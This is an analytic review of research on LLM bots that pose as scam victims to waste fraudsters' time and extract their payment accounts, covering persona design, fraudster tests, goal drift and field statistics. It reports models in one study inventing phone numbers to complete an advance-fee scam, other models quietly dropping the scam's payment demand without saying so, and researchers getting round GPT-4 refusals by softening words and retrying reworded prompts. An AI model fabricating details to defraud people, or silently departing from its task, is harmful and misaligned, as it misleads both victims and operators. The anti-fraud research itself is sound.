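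The bots look better in field reports, but people were helping them. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM pose as a customer to 53 people selling sexual video chats on Telegram, a messaging app. Of the 38 who answered, 30 carried on naturally and gave at least one way to pay. But the researchers checked every message before it went out, and the median conversation lasted three rounds.

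In the most recent evidence, the models play the fraudster. In November 2026, for *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), Squire told ten current models to pose as a seller giving away patio furniture and to collect a delivery fee in advance. Each model also played the buyers. One type of buyer wouldn't pay without some sign of a real person, such as a full name or a phone number. The seller's prompt contained neither, so the seller was in much the same position as the 2023 bots when a fraudster asked for WhatsApp. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid every time. DeepSeek's model did the same in eight, and its reasoning described the number as "fabricated but consistent".

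Other models still broke character, mainly because they recognized the scam. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark stepped out of the role in 59 to give the buyer safety advice. A baiter deceives only a fraudster, so models may well refuse that role less often than they refused to play these sellers.

In 88 of its conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in the sale but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which defeated the purpose of the scam. It openly declined the script in half of these and simply offered honest terms in the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro also dropped the demand for advance payment when the suspicious buyer held out, without any sign in their messages that something was wrong. A baiter that did the same would keep its persona and chat pleasantly with the fraudster but never ask for the account number. An operator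 who checked only for broken personas would think the baiter was working.

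## What breaks when fraudsters test a bot or move it to another app?

The 2023 email baiters typically got two or three replies, which gave a fraudster little time to check who was writing. In romance and investment frauds, the fraudster may spend weeks winning a victim's trust before mentioning money, so a fake victim wastes more of the fraudster's time and is worth checking for. The best record of an LLM under such scrutiny comes from Chatterbox, which Spokoyny and colleagues ran for seven weeks in July and August 2025.

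### How Chatterbox met its fraudsters

Chatterbox waited for fraudsters to write first. Its 37 personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, where software liked and reposted popular posts to get the personas noticed. Over the seven weeks, 4,725 fraudster accounts made contact. A staff member picked out new messages that looked like scams and sent a stock greeting, and the LLM wrote the replies after that. The team engaged 568 accounts this way.

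Spokoyny and colleagues analyzed only conversations of at least ten turns. These averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days. Fraudsters sent about two messages for each one from the bot. The cutoff excludes any fraudster who recognized the bot immediately and left, so averages across everyone who got a reply would be lower.

Staff also did a good deal of the work. They approved the first ten exchanges with each fraudster. After that the bot could reply alone, but it paused for staff after every ten further messages from the fraudster and whenever a photo or a change of app came up. Staff could choose among several replies, edit one or write their own. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report how often they did any of these.

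### Questions, selfies and a codeword

In most conversations, the fraudster tried to find out whether the persona was a real person. Some asked outright, "there are a lot of fake people here, are you a real person?" Others asked questions that anyone could answer without thinking, such as what the persona was having for breakfast. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report exactly how many of these questions there were or how often a bad answer ended the conversation.

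Requests for selfies came up in 20.1% of conversations. The team had prepared four photos of each persona. They started from real selfies, used an image model to replace the faces with invented ones, and generated more poses of the same invented person. Someone checked each picture for visible flaws, and the team compressed the files to make them look like ordinary phone photos.

The bot sent a photo in 9.4% of conversations, a little under half of those in which the fraudster wanted one. Most of the shortfall arose because Chatterbox could send photos only on WhatsApp, where it met 83.7% of requests. But 44% of the requests came on Truth Social or Bluesky, where the bot had to make an excuse, such as that the upload kept failing.

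Chatterbox's four photos of the persona are enough for a fraudster who just wants to see a face, but they wouldn't satisfy one who asked for a picture of the persona holding today's newspaper. Chatterbox also couldn't talk on the phone or appear on video.

The oddest test was a codeword, "alaye", which some Nigerian fraudsters slip into a conversation early on to find out whether the other party is a fellow fraudster. In Herley's terms, this weeds out one kind of non-viable target with little effort. Chatterbox's bot didn't recognize the word and wrote, "Sorry what does alaye mean?"

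Failing to recognize the codeword was probably the best response available. Fraudsters use it to check whether the other person is also a fraudster, and a real victim wouldn't know it either. A model that recognized the word and explained its use would have raised more suspicion. Knowing too much is a general problem for a persona, and Spokoyny and colleagues had instructed theirs not to answer trivia questions.

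A transcript often doesn't show whether a bot has failed a test. In the Telegram study by Yao and colleagues, eight sellers stopped cooperating before giving payment details. The researchers guessed that these sellers had recognized the bot, but none said so, and one kept talking for five rounds. The researchers also counted the 30 sellers who did give payment details as fooled. That is also a guess, since a seller who suspects a bot may still send it a payment code in case it is a customer.

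### What went wrong, and what the designers did about it

Spokoyny and colleagues describe various other failures, many from pilot runs, but don't say how common each one was before or after the fix.

| Failure | Engineering answer |
|---|---|
| The bot wrote "good morning" in the evening, or ignored a gap of several days | Put the persona's local time on every message |
| It tried to send a selfie through an app where it couldn't | Put the name of the app on every message |
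| It wrote the fraudster's lines as well as its own | Force each output into a fixed format with a single reply |
| It added a comment about whether its reply was appropriate | Use the same fixed format |
| It made tool calls that the team had disabled | Search messages for keywords instead, and have a person confirm the action |
| It could invent a phone number for itself | Have it ask for the fraudster's number and never give one |
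| Earlier models refused, rambled or produced streams of emoticons | Have people pick the best of several replies, then change the model |

The time errors occur because an LLM has no clock. Unless someone writes the time into its context window, it has to guess from the conversation, so a fraudster can test it by asking about breakfast. Besides adding the time, the team gave the personas a daily routine, with work from nine to five on weekdays and meals at normal hours. The bot also apologized for a silence only if it had lasted more than about eight hours or run into another day.

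Other systems have had the same trouble. In *Honeypot LLM*, Eder (2025) had GPT-4o play Cindy Jenkins, a woman from Ohio, in 903 conversations between October 2024 and February 2025, nearly all by email. The bot struggled when a fraudster asked for the local time. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025), a paper on decoy computer systems that attract hackers, notes that LLMs posing as computers also struggle to give the correct date and time.

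In each case the model lacked a fact that a real person (or a real computer) would have had. The 2023 bots had this problem when a fraudster wanted his first email back. On Instagram, Eder found that fraudsters impersonating celebrities expected Cindy to know who they were, but the software hadn't passed their usernames or profile pictures to the model.

Giving the bot the fact doesn't always help, though. Eder's instructions told the bot that its messages would go out by email, but it sometimes asked for an email address to send documents to, even though it was already writing to one.

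The bot sometimes wrote the fraudster's lines because the line after a reply in a transcript often belongs to the other speaker. The comments about appropriateness probably also come from the assistant's training. Chatterbox deals with both problems by structured decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break a required format. The format has room for only one message, so the model can't write the fraudster's answer as a separate turn.

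Structured decoding constrains the form of a reply but not what it says, so a model could still put its comment inside the message. Spokoyny and colleagues found that it reduced these errors, but some outputs still broke the format and the software had to request them again.

A tool call is an output that makes other software do something, such as send a photo. The models made these calls unreliably, sometimes even when the team had explicitly turned the feature off. Instead of relying on the model, the team now uses software to look for phone numbers and words that suggest a selfie request, and a person decides whether to act. This seems sensible, because a selfie sent at the wrong moment is hard to explain away, but it means Chatterbox can't change apps or send a photo without staff.

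The refusals came mainly from the first models the team tried, OpenAI's and Meta's Llama 3. These often wouldn't reveal personal details, even invented ones, or go along with a fraudster's requests. They were also so wordy that some fraudsters asked if they were talking to an AI. At first, staff picked the best of several replies, but this took too much time. The team eventually used DeepSeek-V3 for the first half of the study and Kimi K2 for the second, because newer open models followed the instructions better and had fewer restrictions.

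Yao and colleagues kept using GPT-4, but their software replaced provocative words in its input with milder ones, so that "nude chat" became "chat". If the model still refused, the software reworded the instructions and tried again, up to three times.

### Answering one redirection with another

The most common pressure on Chatterbox was a request to continue on another app. Spokoyny and colleagues report such requests in 63.4% of conversations when giving their results, but in about a third when describing the system. The 63.4% is the better figure for requests, because a third is close to the share of conversations that moved to another app (254 of 765).

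The paper also gives two medians for the first mention of another app, 11 messages and 24. Eleven is more likely to be right, since 24 is also the paper's median for the first phone number.

Fraudsters may ask to move because social networks look for fraud and private messaging apps make it harder to see, so the request doesn't mean that they suspect a bot. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. One explained that WeChat has strict rules, so "we often use the excuse of friend request restrictions" to get the target onto QQ, another Chinese messaging app. In *ScamChatBot* (2024), Acharya, Sautter and colleagues found that scammers who offer to recover locked accounts also steer people toward a few communication channels.

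Chatterbox answers with excuses of its own. It can follow a fraudster only to WhatsApp, but it is instructed not to say so until the fraudster has listed some apps and given at least one username or number. Every account the fraudster offers in the meantime is useful evidence. The bot then insists on WhatsApp. It might say that it deleted Telegram to save space or forgot its password, ordinary problems that a middle-aged user might well have.

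The tactic depends on the fraudster wanting the conversation more than a particular app. WhatsApp was the first app named in 54% of the requests, so the bot often didn't have to argue for it. Telegram came next with 18.8%. Many fraudsters who preferred another app accepted WhatsApp anyway, but one replied, "I don't use WhatsApp", and suggested that the persona install Telegram again. The conversation then can't move to either app unless the bot or the fraudster drops an excuse.

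Moving to another app also causes problems. Chatterbox had only eight WhatsApp accounts, and personas with the same first name shared one. If a fraudster wrote to the account called Alex, the software couldn't tell whether the message was for Alex Johnson or Alex Williams. So the bot asked for the fraudster's number, a person approved the move, and the bot wrote first with a line such as "hey, this is Alex from Bluesky". The conversation history carried over to WhatsApp. This procedure also stopped the bot from inventing phone numbers.

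Eder's bot had instructions to reintroduce itself and acknowledge the change of app naturally. It once told a fraudster it was writing by email "as we've transitioned from Instagram!" The fraudster had suggested email, so the message made sense, but few people would put it like that. Only 20 of Eder's 535 dialogues with more than two messages changed platform. The system couldn't follow fraudsters to WhatsApp, and nearly all its conversations started by email, which fraudsters may have less reason to leave.

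The change of app may also bring in a new person. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes job scams in which a supposed recruiter makes the offer and then hands the victim over to a "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram. Their system contacted 7,028 numbers between April 2025 and January 2026, and 1,901 replied. It kept each persona's details in a database so that the trainer would hear the same story as the recruiter. Eder's software checked for similar handovers by email, where a "lawyer" might write from another address.

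Unlike Chatterbox, Pitumpe and Rahmati's system was limited by WhatsApp's rule that business accounts can't start conversations with strangers. The system therefore told the recruiter about the rule and asked for the trainer to write first, or for another app such as Telegram. This resembled the excuse that the compound worker described, although here the restriction was real.

The restriction also affected their data. Of the 521 conversations whose route they list, 294 moved from text messages to Telegram and only 53 to WhatsApp, even though the scammers preferred WhatsApp. In Chatterbox, all the moves were to WhatsApp. Where conversations end up therefore reflects the bot's accounts as much as the fraudsters' habits.

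### Did moving make the conversations longer?

Chatterbox's conversations were much longer if they moved to WhatsApp:

| Route | Conversations | Median messages | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Truth Social | 146 | 21 | 28.0 |
| Stayed on Bluesky | 365 | 19 | 23.9 |
| Truth Social to WhatsApp | 118 | 73 | 96.0 |
| Bluesky to WhatsApp | 136 | 55 | 71.8 |

Spokoyny and colleagues rightly describe this only as a correlation, because a conversation has to last for a while before it can move. Fraudsters who shared a phone number did so at a median of 24 messages, which is already longer than the typical conversation that never moved. A fraudster who lost interest after 15 messages usually had no chance to move. The two groups of conversations would therefore differ in length even if moving had no effect.

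The system itself also ended some conversations early. A fraudster sometimes wrote to several personas, and two of them, both called Alex for example, might share a WhatsApp account. If he was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp when his conversation with the other reached the point of moving there, the software stopped the second conversation so that he wouldn't notice the shared account. The stopped conversation then counted as one that had not moved to WhatsApp.

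Timing makes the comparison even less reliable. Early in the study, some personas had no WhatsApp account, and many of the shortest conversations date from then. The study switched from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 halfway through. If Kimi K2 was better at keeping people talking, its conversations would have been longer in the same weeks that moving to WhatsApp became easier.

The fraudsters who moved to another app were probably also more interested than those who didn't, since they handed over a phone number and settled for a second-choice app instead of dropping the subject.

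Moving to WhatsApp could still have prolonged conversations, because it was the only place where the bot could send a photo, and a fraudster who gets one may well stay longer. Researchers could test this by waiting until a fraudster has given a WhatsApp number, then choosing at random whether the bot moves at once or makes excuses for a week. They would count only the messages sent after that choice. Satyam and colleagues note that evaluations of baiters have mainly measured how engaging the bots are, so it would be useful to know what makes a conversation long.

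### When the fraudster wants something done

An excuse can put off a request for a photo, but sooner or later the fraudster wants the victim to do something. In Chatterbox's 28-day conversation, the bot had already said it owned an iPhone 12 and had a little over $300 in bitcoin when the fraudster pushed the trading app, so it could hardly claim to have no phone or no money. The team ended the conversation without ever saying the app was installed, and the fraudster wrote, "I'm very worried about you".

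Job scammers check more closely. They have victims rate products on a fake website, and they often ask for screenshots to prove that the victim has opened an account and finished the tasks. Chatterbox can't produce screenshots. Pitumpe and Rahmati dealt with this by having an automated browser register on the scammers' websites, log in and take screenshots. The bot could then truthfully say it had an account. But a person had to enter the web address and referral code each time, and staff also stepped in when the LLM's replies looked artificial.

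Eder's bot had no such help and couldn't sign a form, fill one in or send a photo, so it was instructed to claim technical difficulties and ask for a written version. Most of its conversations ended when the fraudster found that the bank details were wrong, or lost patience waiting for a payment or a completed form. Eder doesn't report how often each happened, but these endings suggest that many fraudsters gave up on Cindy because she was useless to them, whether or not they thought she was real.

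Human baiters had longer conversations with fraudsters than Eder's bot did. Eder's 535 dialogues had a median of 15 messages, compared with 37 in the archive of human baiting that Chen and colleagues used. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Eder wanted the bot to behave like a victim rather than waste as much time as possible, and people may have preferred to share their longer conversations. Human baiters don't pay either, but they may last longer partly because they can fill in a form and return it with mistakes, such as a wrong account number or a signature on the wrong page.

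## Why do bots lose sight of their goal or repeat it too often?

Eder's bot lost many fraudsters because it couldn't do what they asked. A bot can also fail at its own goal of getting information from the fraudster. It may chat without ever asking for his details, or ask for them in every message until he realizes he is talking to a machine. Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues (2025) write in *Puppeteer* that an LLM given a specific task, such as extracting information, can lose its focus or become "hyperfocused and repetitive". Their bot, also called Puppeteer, uses ordinary software to track the conversation and choose an instruction for each of the LLM's replies.

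Fixing one of these failures tends to cause the other. If an operator reminds the bot of its goal in every prompt, the bot will lose sight of the goal less often but repeat it too much.

### Where drift and repetition come from

Before LLMs, these failures belonged to different kinds of bot. *Agenda Pushing in Email to Thwart Phishing* (Cho, Bartlett and Freedman, 2021) describes an earlier version of Puppeteer and shows what each of its parts did alone. A scammer wrote, "Are you interested in a job? Let's set up a meeting." The scripted part ignored his question and asked where he was based and what time suited him. A small language model said that yes, it had been looking for a job, but asked for nothing. Cho and colleagues put the two kinds of reply one after the other in the same email. A modern LLM can write one smooth message that answers the scammer and asks for information, but it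 may still get the balance wrong over a long conversation.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, though each step may look reasonable. A scam-baiting bot has two subgoals, to keep the fraudster talking and to get his details. It loses sight of the details if the first takes over, and asks for them too often if the second does. One of the paper's examples is an agent that keeps searching a topic after finding what it needed, so repetition can itself be a form of drift.

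Drift is the more natural failure for a chat model, because every message from the fraudster gives it something to respond to. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs providing emotional support gave advice in 64 to 89% of their turns and asked questions in only 25 to 34%, while human supporters asked questions in 42%. A bot that answers more than it asks would make it easier for a fraudster to keep the conversation on his own questions.

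Once a bot has drifted from its goal, its earlier messages may keep it from returning. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and found that most of the recent ones held to their goal under pressure. But they often drifted when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A scam-baiting bot's context includes its own past replies, so ten friendly messages without a request could plausibly make another one more likely.

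In an extreme form of drift, the agent takes on the other party's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had LLM customers deal with LLM sellers over things like hotel rooms and cars. An agent started to talk like the other party in 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, typically after seven or more turns. The customer did this more often than the seller. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more examples of the company's side. If so, a baiter posing as the customer of a fake company would be more prone to this drift.

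Repetition has a separate cause, which is that LLMs tend to make the same conversational move, such as giving advice or asking a question, twice in a row. Zhan and colleagues also measured how often a move reappeared in the next turn. The probability was 0.27 for people and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models are old, but Puppeteer used GPT-3.5 too. A standard score for similarity of meaning barely differed between people and LLMs, so it did not detect the repetition. "Could I have your number?" and "What's the best way to call you back?" have few words in common, but a fraudster will notice that they are the same request. The wording can also repeat. In the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, the same requests for bank details recurred across many conversations.

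### How Puppeteer chooses a reply

Puppeteer keeps a separate state machine for each item it tries to collect, such as an address or a phone number. A state machine records which of a few situations a process is in and has rules for moving between them. In the address machine's start state, the bot asks for the address. If the fraudster gives all of it, the machine finishes. If he gives only a city, the machine moves to a partial state and the bot asks for the rest. Any other answer counts as pushback, which Charnsethikul and colleagues divide into five kinds.

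Each reply takes four steps:

1. **Classify the message.** The software first searches for text in the right format, such as a phone number. If it finds none, ChatGPT estimates how likely it is that the fraudster is asking for the victim's details ("ask"), offering help ("assist"), claiming that there is a problem ("issue"), refusing ("refusal") or saying something unrelated ("general").
2. **Update the state.** The software combines these estimates with its previous view of the conversation and takes the most probable state as the current one.
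3. **Choose an instruction.** It picks one at random from a short list for that state.
4. **Write the reply.** The LLM receives the last eight messages and five guidelines. Four are always the same, including to write one sentence and not to repeat what someone has already said. The fifth is the chosen instruction.

The five kinds of pushback came from ten practice conversations between volunteers, whose messages ChatGPT sorted into groups.

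The update in the second step works as follows. Let P(s) be the old probability of state s, I(s) the classifier's estimate for that kind of pushback, and m the largest of the classifier's estimates. The new probability is:

P′(s) = [(1 − m) · P(s) + m · I(s)] / Z

Z is the sum of the expression in brackets over all five states, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The division is necessary because the classifier makes a separate estimate for each kind, and these estimates may add up to more than 1.

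In the paper's example, Puppeteer asks for a phone number and the fraudster answers, "Why don't you give me your number and then I'll call you?" The classifier assigns 0.88 to "ask", so m is 0.88 and the old probabilities have a weight of only 0.12.

| State | Old probability | Classifier's estimate | Weighted sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.797 | 0.67 |
| Assist | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.08 |
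| Issue | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.16 |
| General | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.054 | 0.05 |

For "ask", the weighted sum is 0.12 × 0.19 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.797. The five sums add up to 1.185, and 0.797 divided by 1.185 is 0.67. "Ask" therefore replaces "general" as the current state.

Because m is the classifier's highest estimate, a clear message replaces almost all of the old state, while an ambiguous one changes it only a little. If the classifier had instead given "ask" 0.3, "assist" 0.25, "general" 0.2, "issue" 0.15 and "refusal" 0.1, "general" would have remained highest at about 0.38, with "ask" at only 0.22.

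This arithmetic has a fairly small effect on what the bot writes. For small talk in the "ask" state, the software picks from three instructions: keep the conversation going, chat with a few typos, or seek an alternative solution. The first two are available after any kind of pushback, and the third is also available in the "refusal" state. So the jump from 0.19 to 0.67 adds only the third instruction as a possibility.

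The formula also can't detect loops, because it doesn't count repetitions. The machine is in much the same state after a fifth refusal in a row as after the second. Puppeteer uses a set of simpler rules to detect loops.

### Rules for a fraudster who stalls

The rules divide the bot's replies into requests and small talk. The bot makes one or two requests, then one reply of small talk, and then returns to requests. If the fraudster reveals something, the next reply is always a request, to keep up the momentum. If he doesn't, the bot asks for a different piece of information after a set number of turns and comes back to the first one later. After 12 turns without progress, it offers one false detail from a prepared profile to encourage the fraudster to share something in return. If this fails, it stops asking and makes conversation until he leaves.

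Each rule deals with a different way of stalling:

| What the fraudster does | What Puppeteer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the subject | Returns to its request after one social reply | The request may ignore something he has just said |
| Meets each request with one of his own | Makes two requests at most, then chats or looks for an alternative | The two may go on exchanging requests |
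| Gives part of an answer | Asks for the missing part immediately | He can hand over details in small pieces |
| Keeps refusing one item | Asks for another, then tries the first again | He may refuse both |
| Wants the victim's details first | Offers a false one after 12 turns | He may check it |
| Reveals nothing at all | Gives up asking and wastes his time | He might have revealed an account later |

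The first rule keeps the bot from losing sight of its goal, the second keeps it from repeating the goal too often, and neither depends on the LLM's judgment. Both rules also control what a reply does, which is where Zhan and colleagues found the repetition. The guideline against repeating things may affect only the wording, and the LLM can't follow it for the whole conversation because it sees only the last eight messages.

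Frequent instructions probably also reduce drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their original instructions levelled off as a conversation went on, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered that level. Puppeteer gives such a reminder at least every other reply.

The rules don't account for fraudsters who lie. Any text in the format of a phone number completes the search for one, so an invented number would make the bot stop asking. In the user study, four of the 19 phone numbers that participants gave Puppeteer were false.

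### What the user study found

Charnsethikul and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the fraudster in a text chat. In one scenario, they claimed to be from Amazon and said a payment had failed. In the other, they worked for an imaginary gift-card company and offered a $100 prize for a $1 shipping fee. Both scams required the victim's address, phone number and credit card details. The researchers didn't tell participants that the victim was a bot, and asked them afterwards whether it had seemed human.

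In each scenario, 22 people talked to Puppeteer and 22 to GPT-3.5 with a fixed prompt and no state machines:

| Result | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Amazon, Puppeteer | Gift card, GPT-3.5 | Gift card, Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the victim human | 12 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Gave at least part of an address | 12 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Gave a full address | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Gave a phone number | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
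| Gave the true phone number | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Average length in messages | 13.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 13.5 |

The best-known figures, 72% against 54% judged human, come from the Amazon scenario. According to the paper's introduction, Puppeteer got 15 addresses and 11 phone numbers in 22 conversations, compared with 12 and 9 for GPT-3.5. This comparison mixes scenarios, because Puppeteer's 11 phone numbers come from the gift-card scenario and GPT-3.5's 12 addresses come from the Amazon one. In the Amazon scenario, Puppeteer got eight phone numbers, one fewer than GPT-3.5, so it didn't win on every measure, contrary to the paper's claim.

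The researchers ran no statistical tests because they had so few conversations. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two bots were equally convincing. That probability is about 35% for 16 against 12, 13% for 14 against 8, and 5% for the two scenarios combined (30 of 44 against 20 of 44). So Puppeteer probably did seem more human, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. In the Amazon scenario, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse than GPT-3.5 to 46 points better. Reliably detecting a true difference of 18 points would take more than 100 people per bot.

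The evidence that Puppeteer extracts more information is weaker. Its lead in addresses comes entirely from partial ones, such as a city and state. Across both scenarios, each bot got 15 full addresses and 15 true phone numbers. Counting partial addresses, Puppeteer got more that matched the participant's assigned profile, 24 against 15. But half of its addresses stayed incomplete, compared with a quarter of GPT-3.5's, even though its rule for following up incomplete answers should have helped.

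The comparison also tests only one of the two failures, repeating the goal too often. The fixed prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask for the fraudster's phone number and address in every message but also not to repeat anything, which almost guaranteed nagging. Puppeteer's better scores may simply mean that asking in about half the messages looks more natural than asking in all of them. A third bot that alternated requests and small talk on a fixed schedule, without a classifier or state machine, would have shown whether the tracking itself improved the scores. A fourth, given its goal only once at the start, would have shown how much an LLM drifts from it.

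The conversations were too short to test the rules for later turns. Charnsethikul and colleagues count each side's message as a turn, so an average conversation of 14 turns had about seven replies from the bot. The rule about offering false details after 12 turns could affect only the last one or two of those replies. A month-long romance scam gives a bot far more chances to lose sight of its goal or repeat itself.

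Finally, the participants were only playing fraudsters. Each had an assigned address and phone number and was told not to invent others. They lost nothing by revealing these details, whereas a real fraudster risks losing a mule account. A researcher watched the chats and reminded participants to follow the instructions, and each received $3 if the team was satisfied with their effort. They may therefore have revealed information more readily than real fraudsters would, but they may also have left sooner because they had no chance of getting a victim's money.

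### How hard a baiter can press

Satyam and colleagues used their model to compare an aggressive baiter, which pushes for account details, with a conservative one, which waits for the fraudster to offer them. They ran no LLMs, so the results follow only from their assumptions. When the simulated fraudster was worst at telling baiters from victims, the aggressive baiter got account details in 22.9% of its conversations and the conservative one in 9.9%. A quarter of the way up their scale of detection ability, the figures were 9.7% and 9.4%. At the top of the scale, they were 3.9% and 3.4%.

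Pressing for details therefore works only while the fraudster doesn't recognize it as a sign of a baiter. Even the aggressive baiter made such requests in just 12.8% of its turns, and it cut them to 4.9% against the most perceptive fraudster. Puppeteer's rules require at least half of its replies in the first 12 turns to be requests. The two kinds of request aren't quite comparable, since people ask a company for its phone number more readily than they ask for a bank account. But Puppeteer keeps to its schedule however suspicious the fraudster becomes, and suspicion isn't one of its five kinds of pushback. If the fraudster asked, "Are you a bot?", the software would have to classify the question as something like "general", and the bot's next reply could well be another request for his phone number.

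## What do field measurements show, and what do they miss?

Real fraudsters have more to lose than the people who tested Puppeteer, so the account details they give are better evidence that a baiter can get useful information. Siadati and colleagues analyzed 154 days of records from a company that baits fraudsters by email. The company took the fraudsters' addresses from spam traps and other baiting platforms, and wrote to 2,638 of them under ten invented identities. A ChatGPT model suggested the replies, and staff checked each one before it was sent. In 466 conversations, the fraudster gave details of an account to pay into.

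### How to score a baiting conversation

The paper proposes eight measures. These five matter most here:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off ratio | Conversations the fraudster answered at least once ÷ all conversations started | 48.7% |
| Disclosure rate | Conversations in which the fraudster revealed an account ÷ all conversations started | 17.66% |
| Disclosure speed | Average turns or days until the fraudster revealed an account, counting successes only | 10.3 turns or 7.4 days |
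| Message freshness | Share of a message's phrases that its side had never used before | 0.415 for the baiter, 0.540 for the fraudsters (four-word phrases) |
| Human acceptance rate | Suggested replies that staff sent unchanged ÷ suggested replies they reviewed | 69.02% |

The take-off ratio depends partly on how old the addresses are. About half of the addresses that yielded no reply were already dead, so the bot got replies from nearly two-thirds of the live ones.

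Disclosure speed counts only the conversations in which the scammer disclosed an account, so a bot that got one account quickly and nothing from anyone else would score very well. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days, and 12.9% came in the first two or three turns, when the bot had written only a message or two. These early disclosures hardly tested the bot, because a fraudster needs the victim to know where to send the money.

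Freshness needs a formula. Let G(m, n) be the set of all runs of n consecutive words in message m, and let H be the set of all such runs that the same side has used before. Then:

Freshness(m, n) = |G(m, n) − H| / |G(m, n)|

The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. "Please send me the account number" contains three four-word runs. If the baiter has used only one of them before, "please send me the", the message's freshness is 2/3, or 0.67.

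H appears to cover every conversation. If it started empty each time, the first message of a conversation would score 1, but first messages scored lowest of all. Freshness therefore shows whether a reader of many of the baiter's emails would notice a pattern, but it can't show whether the bot is stuck in a loop with one fraudster. It also tends to fall as H grows, because fewer phrases remain new.

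The 69% acceptance rate is doubtful because it conflicts with other figures that Siadati and colleagues report. Staff accepted 51.5% of suggestions unchanged in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones, so the overall rate should fall between those two figures. Their breakdown of edits by size accounts for 58.2% of suggestions, which would leave about 42% unchanged.

They take the higher acceptance in successful conversations as a sign that acceptance tracks success. They may be right, but acceptance could also be higher because a cooperative fraudster makes the bot's task easier. If he is about to name an account, the model only has to ask where to send the money, and staff have no reason to change that question.

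### How many fraudsters revealed an account?

The abstract gives a disclosure rate of about 32%, which covers only conversations that the fraudster answered. Different passages of the paper count these conversations differently:

| Passage | Successes | Answered conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure rate | 466 | 1,468 (implied) | 31.74% |
| Same successes, using the paper's count of answered conversations | 466 | 1,285 | 36.3% |
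| Analysis of conversation length | 509 | 1,599 | 31.8% |
| Analysis of silences | 33 | 1,285 | 2.6% |

The 1,468 seems to be the total of 2,638 conversations minus the 1,170 that went unanswered. But elsewhere the paper lists 1,285 conversations that fraudsters answered, which leaves 183 in neither count.

The count of 1,599 can't be right for this dataset. The 509 successes in that passage averaged 23.4 messages and the 1,090 failures averaged 6.9, which makes about 19,400 messages, more than the 18,797 in the whole dataset.

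The safest figure is 17.66% of all conversations, because its parts add up. It is hard to say how good that is, because the company didn't run a template bot for comparison. A fixed email asking where to send the money might have got many of the same accounts. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many of the accounts were distinct, or how many a bank later closed.

### Did human editing help?

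For 120 days, staff sent the model's suggestions as they stood. For another 34 days, they could edit them first.

| Result | LLM only | Human-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 1,865 | 773 |
| Conversations answered | 891 (47.8%) | 394 (51.0%) |
| Disclosures, worked out from the rates | 332 | 134 |
| Disclosure rate, all conversations | 17.80% | 17.34% |
| Disclosure rate, answered conversations, as published | 30.91% | 34.01% |
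| Disclosure rate, answered conversations, recalculated | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Average turns to disclosure | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Average days to disclosure | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Days until 90% of disclosures had arrived | 25.3 | 7.5 |

The paper concludes that human oversight makes disclosure slightly more likely, but this depends on the inconsistent count. The published rate for the human-edited period uses its 394 answered conversations as the denominator, while the LLM-only rate uses 1,074 instead of 891. With the correct denominator, the LLM-only rate is higher. A gap of this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so editing made no clear difference to how often fraudsters revealed an account.

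Human editing may have made disclosure faster, but the company didn't assign fraudsters to the two methods at random. The periods differed in length, and staff changed the prompts over the five months. The share of fraudsters who answered was also three percentage points higher in the human-edited period, although staff couldn't edit the first message. Siadati and colleagues reasonably suggest that this difference was random.

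The averages also overstate the gap in speed. The median disclosure took 3.2 days in the human-edited period and 3.3 days overall, so a typical disclosure took about the same time under either method. Most of the difference comes from a minority of very slow disclosures in the LLM-only period. Conversations that began in the 34-day period may have had less time to produce slow disclosures. The difference in turns (10.8 versus 9.1) is less than one full exchange.

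Days to disclosure also include the time fraudsters waited for staff to approve replies. The baiter took 10.7 hours to reply on average, so faster approvals could have led fraudsters to disclose accounts sooner, even with the same messages. Staff also read each "LLM only" message before sending it, so the model was still supervised.

### When is a silent fraudster gone?

Siadati and colleagues looked at the longest silence that each fraudster eventually broke. This silence lasted more than a day in 52.1% of conversations, more than two days in 34.5% and more than a week in 13.5%. It lasted more than 28 days in 5%, so they suggest that an operator can close a conversation after 28 days of silence with 95% confidence.

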